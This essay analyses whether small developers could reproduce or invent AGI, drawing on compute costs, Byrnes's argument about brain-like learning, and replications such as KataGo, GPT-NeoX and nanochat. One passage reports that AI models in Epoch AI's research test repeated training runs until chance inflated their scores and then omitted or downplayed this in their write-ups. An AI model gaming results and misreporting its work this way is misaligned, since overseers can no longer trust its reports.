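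A several-fold saving in compute closes much of the gap for a lab with a tenth of a frontier company's resources, but leaves most of it open for a small developer with a thousandth. The frontier company can also keep its best model private or sell access only to selected customers. Some companies have accused rivals of distilling their models without permission.

The usual way of counting compute makes distillation look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT for 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed. The $1,700 for the later run likewise leaves out Alibaba's pretraining of the student and DeepSeek's training of the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recommends distillation as economical and effective, but expects that going beyond human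 intelligence may still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error learning.

A small developer's cheapest gains may therefore depend on someone else having trained a large model first. This wouldn't prevent a small developer from reproducing AGI if its creators let people use it and the developer could collect enough of its outputs. But a group trying to invent AGI would have to rely on public text, published methods and its own ideas. Patel and Han's 1.9-fold a year is the closest available figure to a measured rate of progress for such a group. At that rate, the cost of a training run that is $140 million today would fall to $1 million in 7.7 years, compared with 4.5 years at a threefold annual rate.

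## Could an undiscovered learning method make AGI cheap all at once?

The yearly gains described in the last two sections come from improving methods that developers already use. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning method that nobody has discovered yet, and he thinks today's trends have no bearing on what it will cost. If he is right, a small group might go within about two years from having nothing that looks like AGI to being able to train one for a few thousand dollars.

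### Five premises

The argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has five premises:

1. The human cortex shows that a fairly simple, general learning method exists.
2. Language models do not use this method and will never become AGI without it.
3. Once researchers have the method, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a system as capable as a person.
4. Between 0 and 30 person-years of work will separate a version that seems irrelevant from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.
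5. Tens of thousands of groups around the world will then be able to train such a system from scratch.

The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and gets its abilities from experience. People with the same basic brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, though evolution had not prepared them for any of these. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice and no change to the brain's basic design. Byrnes expects AGI to pick up new jobs in the same way.

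Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the neocortex's six layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that sees, talks and founds companies. The existing simulations are toy models with no practical use.

He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, so they quickly learn what people already know but have trouble going further. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, while a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce a sentence. One reader replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents trained from scratch in a shared world developed a simple language of their own. Those agents learned by trial and error instead of by imitating text, so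 the experiment shows little about language models, but it does suggest that inventing a language doesn't require an unknown learning method.

Byrnes thinks training might take many months on one gaming card. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which would cost about $7,000 to rent. At 25 percent utilisation, they would do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks, about a thirtieth of the 10²³ FLOP that Byrnes's own estimate of the brain's speed implies for a lifetime of learning. To train with so little compute, the program would have to learn from much less experience than a person does, or do much less arithmetic than neurons do. But even 10²³ FLOP would cost only $140,000 to $220,000, which many small developers could pay.

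The 30 person-years cover only the last stretch of research. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes earlier, before the method can do anything that language models can't. He compares the last stretch to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little more. Developers could also make a human-level system larger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would become much more useful once somebody understood the overall design. By contrast, in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, crossing the same gap in ability takes millions of person-years of research.

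Byrnes guesses that the method will arrive in 5 to 25 years. A small group that sets out to find it can't plan on 30 person-years being enough, because nobody knows how much work has to come first.

### Does deep learning already do what the cortex does?

Some critics doubt that the cortex uses a powerful learning method that researchers have yet to discover. One commenter cited Beren Millidge, a researcher who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and has written that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Brains don't seem to use the exact procedure that trains artificial networks, but they might get much the same result in a different way. In that case, researchers could study the cortex for decades without noticing that they already had its algorithm.

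The same commenter pointed out that several designs other than the Transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as it does. If very different networks reach similar performance, the design may matter little, and most progress may come from larger training runs. Another reader answered that these networks may share a limit because they all learn mainly by predicting text. Their similar scores therefore can't show how well a system that learns differently would do.

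A third reader, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), thought the cortex builds a model of the world by making predictions, roughly as Transformers do. On this view, language models lack something like the brain's other parts, and AGI will probably be a language model with additions. If so, developers would still have to pay for the language model.

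People learn a language from far less text than language models need, which is the best evidence that the brain learns differently. But the brain may need less text because it uses more computation on each word, so its method might be expensive to run on a graphics card.

### Will language models stall?

Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that he believed language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever developers added to them. He did not argue for this in that post, and expected to find out quite soon whether it was true. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that models would "plateau", because a chess program can keep improving at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He still expected language models to struggle with problems unlike anything in books, on the internet or in the data companies commission.

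Results from 2026 count against this expectation, at least in mathematics. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. No book contained the proof, so the AI did not find it by imitation. Trial-and-error learning may explain how models go beyond what people know, because a computer can check a proof or run a program and reward the model when it works.

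Much of what Byrnes says an AGI must be able to do has no such check. A model that founded a company, as his test requires, would have to wait years to find out whether its plan had worked. He also thinks a model that keeps training on its own conclusions will lock in its mistakes and get worse. A critic replied that people accumulate knowledge by running experiments, reviewing one another's results and writing textbooks, rather than by trusting their first thoughts. The critic argued that teams of AI agents could produce training material for their successors in a similar way.

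Byrnes's prediction looks less likely than it did when he made it, though a mathematical proof does not refute it. A cheaper method could exist even if the prediction is wrong. Language models might become AGI at great expense, and someone might find the brain's method afterwards. Small developers would then be too late to invent AGI, but they could still reproduce it at a much lower cost.

### Would someone have found it already?

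AI companies spend billions of dollars a year and would profit enormously from a method that needed a thousandth of the compute. Christiano has argued along these lines that valuable breakthroughs seldom stay undiscovered long enough for a small group to find them. Byrnes concedes that such long-overlooked ideas are rare but gives some examples. Travellers carried suitcases for a long time before anyone put wheels on them, and baseball players adopted the "torpedo" bat, with its thickest part moved towards the hands, only in 2025. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

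Byrnes also used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, arguing that the failure of a million-dollar prize to produce a proof did not show that no proof existed, or that any proof had to be complicated. The events of November 2026 bear out the first point. They also suggest that a problem people could not solve in 167 years without AI may be solved by whoever has good enough AI, but Byrnes does not expect the new learning method to appear that way.

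Until recently, few people could have tested an algorithm like the brain's at full size. One reader estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If researchers need many attempts at that size, they have only just become able to afford a serious search. This supports Byrnes's view less than it might seem to, because he thinks progress will come first from toy models, which researchers could already afford decades ago.

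### All at once, or in many steps?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that a much better method may exist but expects it to arrive gradually. He thinks researchers would first find an inefficient version, which might need a thousand times as much computation as the brain to match an expert. They would probably combine it with language models, so it would first appear as another improvement to existing products.

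By Carlsmith's central figure, a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A method a thousand times less efficient would take 10²⁷ FLOP and cost at least $1.4 billion, which only a very large company could pay. The cost would then take at least four and a half years to fall to $10 million if efficiency tripled every year, or at least two years if efficiency rose tenfold a year. Greenblatt expects someone with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

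He doesn't think a simple core means quick development either. The essentials of a modern language model would fit into a thirty-page guide, he says, but getting from the basic idea to today's models took many years of research. Byrnes takes the same history as a sign that development could be quick, which alarms him. Language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and those five years included building huge data centers and training a new workforce, neither of which his method would need.

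Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from weak human play to the level of the best humans. He estimates that even for AlphaZero, going from a skilled player to one far better than any human took about 30 to 300 times as much computation. But if a human-level system cost $7,000 to train, in line with Byrnes's prices, 300 times as much would be $2.1 million, still within a small developer's budget. The objection is stronger if the human-level system costs a million dollars or more.

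Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if the method had a problem that was slow to fix. More speed, size or copies couldn't make up for this problem, or the system would already be superintelligent. It would have to hold the method back through hundreds of person-years of experiments while still leaving it able to do impressive things, and he can't think of such a problem. Greenblatt answers that the problem would be the algorithm's own inefficiency, which researchers would reduce through many improvements, much as they have with language models.

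The history of language models partly supports both views. Two changes account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so progress has not been an even series of small steps, but both changes helped most in large training runs. In July 2026, Byrnes added to his post that the usual story of a long series of improvements is somewhat misleading, and that it is partly true only because language models depend on data and compute. He developed this view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His argument would be a good answer if brain-like AGI depended on neither, but that is the point in dispute.

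### What it costs to discover an algorithm

The price of a training run matters only after somebody has found the method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation it took to find past methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded how much hardware the researchers had used, because some methods need many chips at once but little total computation.

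| Innovation | What it does | Computation in the original experiments | Peak speed of the hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each token draw on all earlier ones | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about $90 today | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Uses chip memory faster | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about $1,400 today | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the training of a model over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

A group with only eight H100s, which today rent for about $16 an hour, could have developed about half of the innovations. So could a group limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. By these figures, a small group would have had enough compute to invent the Transformer.

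However, Barnett counted only published experiments. He left out failed ideas, the earlier work that successful ideas built on, and later tests in larger models. He also could not include the many methods that companies keep secret. Discovering the Transformer therefore cost more than the $90 needed to demonstrate it.

Discovery is also becoming more expensive. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the experiments behind each innovation used about 2.5 times more computation every year, while the computation available per dollar grew about 1.3-fold, so the cost of a typical innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will require 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. That much computation costs $1.4 million to $2.2 million today, so a well-funded small developer could afford a few such projects but not a broad search.

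DeepSeek-V3 shows what a group with fewer chips can do. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek-V3's most useful innovations work best at scale, and DeepSeek is a company with far more computing power than any university group.

All of Barnett's examples are improvements to deep learning, so the trend may not hold for a method from neuroscience. If a full-size test really cost $7,000, ten million dollars would pay for more than 1,400 of them, and a company with a billion dollars could run a hundred times as many. The extra tests would help only if the company's researchers were trying the right kind of idea, and Byrnes thinks most are busy with language models instead.

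### Can AI find a better method by itself?

AI may soon do much of the search for a new learning method. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful research tools, like search engines and programming software, but not to discover the method themselves. Epoch AI tested whether models could make a much smaller discovery.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to invent a post-training technique that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth about $6,000 at the price used here, and no internet access.

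GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's method appeared to copy earlier work, and a more generous score of 35 percent did not account for the method slowing down training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better result. Both predicted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up and Sol left them out. A small team that relied on such a model would have to check everything it reported.

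Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper's text. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes another benchmark, in which five models had 12 hours and H100s to work on 25 machine-learning research problems, and all five missed the target.

In these tests, a model must do a whole research project alone. AI can still help human researchers a great deal, as METR found when it studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models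 from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

The result surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

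Doubling the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks is different from finding a new way to learn. Epoch AI's test is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, though even there the models only had to add a technique to an existing system. The test covered a single invention, and the best models are improving quickly, so the 15 percent figure is a poor guide to how they will perform in a few years. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already had in mathematics.

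A computer can check a finished proof for very little money, but testing a training method requires training models with it, and those models have to be large if the method's benefits appear only at scale. An AI that produced a thousand promising ideas a day would give a small developer more than it could test.

### Why automated research favours large companies

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this dependence on experiments with a formula that he takes from Greenblatt:

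pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and AI, and research compute is the computing power they use for experiments. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling labour and research compute together makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that if AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. Taking that into account, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

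Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the evidence differently. He believes labour had accelerated while compute growth had not, which would rule out the view that progress can go no faster than compute allows. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if many new algorithms work only in larger runs. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

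The formula implies that a small group with as much research labour as a frontier company but a thousandth of its compute would progress at roughly 1/22 of the company's pace. In practice, the group would have much less labour too, because AI systems that do research run on chips. With a thousandth of both, it would progress at roughly a thousandth of the pace. Nobody has tested the formula across such a wide gap, and it describes research on today's models, where experiments take a lot of compute.

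Large companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that these companies use their AIs with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders can. So if automated research finds the brain's learning method, or one as good, a frontier company will probably find it first. A small group has a better chance if the discovery depends on an unusual idea that is cheap to test and that the companies and their AIs have overlooked.

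### Would the method stay secret?

Tens of thousands of groups could build AGI only if they learned how, and a company that found the method would have strong reason to hide it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how closely companies already guard such knowledge. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

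A small group might also keep quiet about its method. If training cost only a few thousand dollars, the group would not need to impress investors or sell an early product to pay for the next run. Byrnes thinks its members would probably rather spend their time improving the system than releasing it, so outsiders might not hear of the method until the system was already superintelligent.

Much of the research that worries Byrnes takes place in the open. Academics working on alternatives to language models publish their papers and code, and they may publish the crucial idea before anyone sees its importance. By the time it looked dangerous or valuable, thousands of people could have copies. Even a company would struggle to keep a simple method secret, because one departing employee could remember it. Byrnes thinks a leading group with excellent secrecy could slow things down by months at best.

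A leak's value to small developers would depend on the cost of the first working version. If ten H100s were enough, anyone who understood the leaked description could start training the same week. If the method still needed a billion-dollar run, the leak would help other large companies first, and small developers would have to wait for somebody to make it cheaper.

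## What have small teams and volunteers reproduced so far?

Students, volunteers and small companies have copied many well-known AI systems, often within two years of the original. But no small group since 2019 is known to have trained a language model from scratch that matched the frontier at the time.

The table lists the best-known attempts. Costs marked "today" are estimates based on the rental price used earlier, and the other costs are those the teams reported.

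| Original | Small-team version | Compute or cost | How close it came | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go), October 2017 | Leela Zero, volunteers, by 2019 | Hundreds of home computers | Top level | Published method, donated compute, some games from Facebook's program |
| AlphaZero (chess), December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero, volunteers, May 2019 | Volunteers' computers | Beat the leading chess program | Published method, donated compute |
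| AlphaZero (Go), December 2017 | KataGo, one programmer, 2019 | 1.4 GPU-years, at most $3,000 today | Beat Facebook's copy of AlphaZero | Published method, employer's chips |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, two students, August 2019 | About $50,000 | Similar | Published method, donated compute |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI, February 2022 | 9 × 10²² FLOP, $200,000 today | Smaller and weaker | Published method, donated compute |
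| AlphaFold 2 (proteins), late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, university group, July 2021 | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, $3,000 today | 80.3% against 90.2% | Outline of the method |
| AlphaFold 2 (proteins), late 2020 | OpenFold, university-led group, June 2022 | Probably similar to the original | About equal | Published method and code |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Sky-T1, university group, January 2025 | Under $450 | Equal in mathematics, worse in science | Alibaba's models and their outputs |
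| o1-preview, September 2024 | s1, university group, January 2025 | 7 chip-hours, $14 today | Better in mathematics, worse in science | Alibaba's model, outputs from Google's |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | TinyZero, university group, January 2025 | Under $30 | Same effect in simple arithmetic tasks | Published method, Alibaba's model |
| First Llama, February 2023 | INTELLECT-1, start-up and partners, November 2024 | 6 × 10²² FLOP, $130,000 today | Roughly equal to the smallest version | Published method, donated compute |
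| GPT-2, February 2019 | nanochat, one programmer, January 2026 | $73 | Slightly better on one set of tests | Public methods and data |

### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, from Google's DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. The network then learns to predict which move the search chose and who won the game. Over millions of games, better predictions make the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and shogi.

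Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, estimated in the mailing-list post *Zero performance* that his home machine would need about 1,700 years to play the 29 million games that DeepMind's program had played. He proposed sharing the work among volunteers but expected only about ten to join, or 80 with a lot of luck. Eighty machines like his would still have needed about 21 years.

More than 500 computers eventually ran his program, Leela Zero. It took over a year to reach the top level, according to a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. Self-play suits volunteers because a home computer can play a whole game by itself and upload only the record. But part of the volunteers' progress came from a large company's computing, because Leela Zero also learned from games by ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks.

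Leela Chess Zero grew out of the same code in January 2018. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of a major computer tournament. DeepMind had withheld some details of AlphaZero until December 2018, and Leela Chess Zero became stronger once the volunteers adopted them.

The people who train Leela's networks have since improved on DeepMind's design. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) compared networks choosing moves without looking ahead, and their small network played better than AlphaZero's with an eighth of the computation per move. They trained a much larger one on eight A100 chips, which by the usual rule took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or $3,000 at today's prices. But it learned from 500 million games that an earlier version had played against itself. With about 200 positions per game and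 600 network evaluations per move, generating those games would have taken up to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1.7 million at the same prices. Almost all the computation in a project like this goes into producing games, and volunteers donate it.

The Go program KataGo shows how much computing a good programmer can save. David Wu started it as a personal project and got computing time from his employer, Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs. That took 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of the 74 used for ELF OpenGo.

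One of his ideas was to have the program play most moves quickly and search longer on only about a quarter of them. The program then finishes more games, so it has more results to learn from, and it still gets some carefully chosen moves to imitate. Another idea was to make the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end. A loss gives the network very little information about which of the 200-odd moves caused it, but a wrong prediction about one corner shows where the network misjudged the position.

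Wu removed the techniques one at a time in shorter runs. Together, the general ones improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.6, and the ones specific to Go by another 2.6. The combined factor is about nine, well short of fifty. He suspects that the techniques help more in longer runs, and that differences in engineering explain some of the remaining gap. Someone trying to build AGI could use only the general techniques.

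By 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Training its newer networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, about thirty times as many as Wu's run. DeepMind had largely moved on to other problems, which helped the volunteers because the level of play they were trying to match was no longer rising.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

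OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first held back the largest version, partly because it feared misuse. In August, before OpenAI released that version, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. They used about $50,000 worth of computing time donated by Google.

GPT-3 was much harder to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and training it probably cost OpenAI several million dollars. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, formed in 2020 after Connor Leahy jokingly suggested that somebody should replicate GPT-3. Google lent the group what EleutherAI later called "a truly irresponsible amount" of computing power, but the volunteers calculated that training a model like GPT-3 would still take them more than two years.

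CoreWeave, a cloud company that had started in cryptocurrency mining, then offered the volunteers its chips for free because it wanted an open model that its customers could use. The volunteers told VentureBeat in early 2021 that they hoped to have one by August.

They published a smaller model six months after that date. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The team believed it was the largest model of its kind whose parameters anyone could download. It did well against GPT-3 versions of similar size but wasn't a replacement for the full model.

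EleutherAI used about 9 × 10²² FLOP to train GPT-NeoX-20B, and divided that compute between parameters and text in the way then thought best. A month after the model's release, DeepMind researchers published their corrected rule for making this division. By their formula, about 10²³ FLOP, only slightly more than EleutherAI had used, would have been enough to reach the group's goal of matching GPT-3.

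Meta published a model of GPT-3's full size in May 2022, two years after the original. By that September, companies and state-backed collaborations had built about a dozen models of similar size. No university, volunteer group or very small company appears to have built one alone. Leahy had expected small groups to fall further behind, telling VentureBeat that "whoever has the biggest computer will make the biggest model".

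### Proteins

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind showed it at a prediction contest in late 2020 but described its design only in outline. A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold from that outline and published it in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

Epoch AI compared RoseTTAFold, the university's network, with AlphaFold 2 on the contest's proteins, using a score for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2 percent. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 V100 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 needed.

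Either run would cost less than $10,000 today. Many laboratories could have paid for AlphaFold 2's training run, so missing knowledge held them back more than missing compute. DeepMind then published the code, and OpenFold, a group led from Columbia University, used it to train a new model from scratch. Even with the code, OpenFold took eleven months to match AlphaFold 2's accuracy, which it did in June 2022.

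### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced Sky-T1, which had cost less than $450 to train. Sky-T1 scored 82.4 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 81.4 percent for o1-preview, but on difficult science questions it scored 56.8 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for o1-preview.

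Sky-T1's $450 paid only for training an existing model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on about 17,000 worked solutions, most of them written by Alibaba's reasoning model. Alibaba had already pretrained the model. It says it trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. At that amount, pretraining a model of this size takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost $7.8 million.

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions made the last step even cheaper. They trained their model, s1, from the same Qwen model on 1,000 solutions by one of Google's Gemini models, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. When s1 is about to end its reasoning too early, a simple program adds the word "Wait", which often makes it go back and find a mistake. s1 did better than o1-preview on competition mathematics but worse on the science questions. It can hardly have learned much new mathematics from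 so few examples, so most of its ability must already have been in the Qwen model.

Jiayi Pan and others at Berkeley built TinyZero to test whether the trial-and-error method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero would work in a small model. They gave a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target, and a program rewarded correct answers. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. The experiment cost less than $30 and came within days of DeepSeek's paper. It confirmed that the method works in a small model, but the resulting model was good at a number game and far less capable than R1.

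Large companies also copied o1 quickly. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks after OpenAI announced it, though this is only word of mouth.

### Training over the internet

Pretraining a language model is harder to divide among volunteers than playing games of Go. In ordinary training, every chip has to combine its changes to the parameters with those from all the other chips after each step. For a 10-billion-parameter model, that means sending tens of gigabytes every few seconds, which home connections can't do.

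DeepMind researchers reduced the communication needed between training sites by having each site train its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or so before the sites average their changes. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in late 2024. About thirty contributors provided chips on three continents. The model was roughly as good as the smallest of Meta's first Llama models, from early 2023.

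The contributors were mostly companies and institutions with racks of H100s, rather than hundreds of people lending their home computers. At most 112 chips worked on the model at once, and Colossus 2 has over 13,000 times that capacity.

Trial-and-error learning is easier to spread across many computers, because a distant computer can attempt a problem by itself and send back the answer, much as Leela's volunteers send back games. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which started from an Alibaba reasoning model and improved on it slightly. For INTELLECT-3, later that year, it went back to a single cluster, running 512 H200 chips for about two months. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.5 million, which a well-funded small developer could afford. But INTELLECT-3 also started from an existing model, this one from Z.ai.

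### GPT-2 for $73

The most careful accounting of falling training costs comes from nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) aimed to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. He measured both his model and GPT-2 with CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 machines for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour each. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which cost $73 at $24 an hour for all eight. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

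In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests a way to divide up the saving. The yearly rates below follow from his factors.

| Source | Saving | Per year | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6 times | 1.29 times | More arithmetic per dollar |
| Algorithms | 5 times | 1.26 times | A better procedure for adjusting parameters, changes to the network |
| Optimisation | 2.5 times | 1.14 times | Faster code for the same arithmetic |
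| Data | 8 times | 1.35 times | Web pages chosen for educational value |
| All four | 600 times | 2.5 times | |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar. Byrnes chose plausible numbers for the others that multiply to the right total, and he says he did not check them in detail. Still, his factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, close to the total that Patel and Han measured over nearly the same years. Excluding hardware gains, the price fell by a factor of 1.9 a year.

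The test probably makes nanochat's training data look better than it is. GPT-2 learned from pages shared on Reddit, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, which should help a model more with exam-like questions than with predicting ordinary writing. The collection also depended partly on a larger model, because its creators had Meta's Llama 3 rate a sample of pages and then trained a small program to imitate the ratings.

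The $73 does not include the experiments that came before. Karpathy took most of the improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss in the least time. He tested many ideas on models that train in about five minutes. Many carried over to the full run, but some did not, and he had to adjust settings again at the larger size.

In March 2026, AI agents spent two days looking for improvements to nanochat and found about twenty, which cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). At Karpathy's price, a 1.80-hour run costs $43, a thousandth of what OpenAI's run cost.

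Finding further savings in a run of this size can cost far more than the savings are worth. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on one part of the contest for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 chip-hours, worth at least $28,000. Their best result reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the 2,990 in the best human entry. METR (2026) values such contests because their public records allow a comparison between agents and people over time.

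GPT-2 was impressive in 2019 because it could write several coherent paragraphs, but it is very weak by today's standards. Training Grok 4 took roughly 20 million times as much computation as nanochat's January run.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, many news reports said DeepSeek had built a rival to OpenAI's best model for less than $6 million. If that were the whole cost, a small developer with $10 million could have done the same.

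The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour to get $5.576 million. According to the report, this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and well over a hundred people worked on the model. The extra training that produced R1 cost another $294,000, by DeepSeek's later account.

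DeepSeek didn't publish the rest of its research spending, but at the companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs made up 10 to 23 percent of research computing. If DeepSeek was within that range, the computing used to develop V3 cost between $24 million and $56 million. DeepSeek is a compute-poor lab, but it could also draw on experience from a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that its parent company, a hedge fund, had built years earlier.

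The $5.6 million is still a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting chips for one run that works the first time. A small group that wanted to reproduce V3 could start from DeepSeek's published method and skip many of the experiments behind it. The group would still have to collect its own training text and keep about 2,000 chips working together for two months.

### How long the lag is

Small teams have taken longer to match language models that cost more to train. Two students matched GPT-2, which cost $43,000 to train, after six months. GPT-3 cost millions, and EleutherAI had not matched it after 21 months. GPT-4 probably cost tens of millions, and the nearest thing to a small-team equivalent is Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its largest version, which has 32 billion parameters and would cost roughly $3 million to train at today's hardware rental prices, came out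 in November 2025, 32 months after GPT-4. It is far better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics but probably worse at recalling facts. The institute has many more staff and much more money than a typical small developer, and it trained Olmo 3 partly on solutions from stronger models.

Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and companies were publishing less about their methods over the same period, so secrecy may explain some of the delay. AlphaFold 2 suggests that secrecy can cause delays, because it was cheap to train, yet matching it exactly still took about a year and a half.

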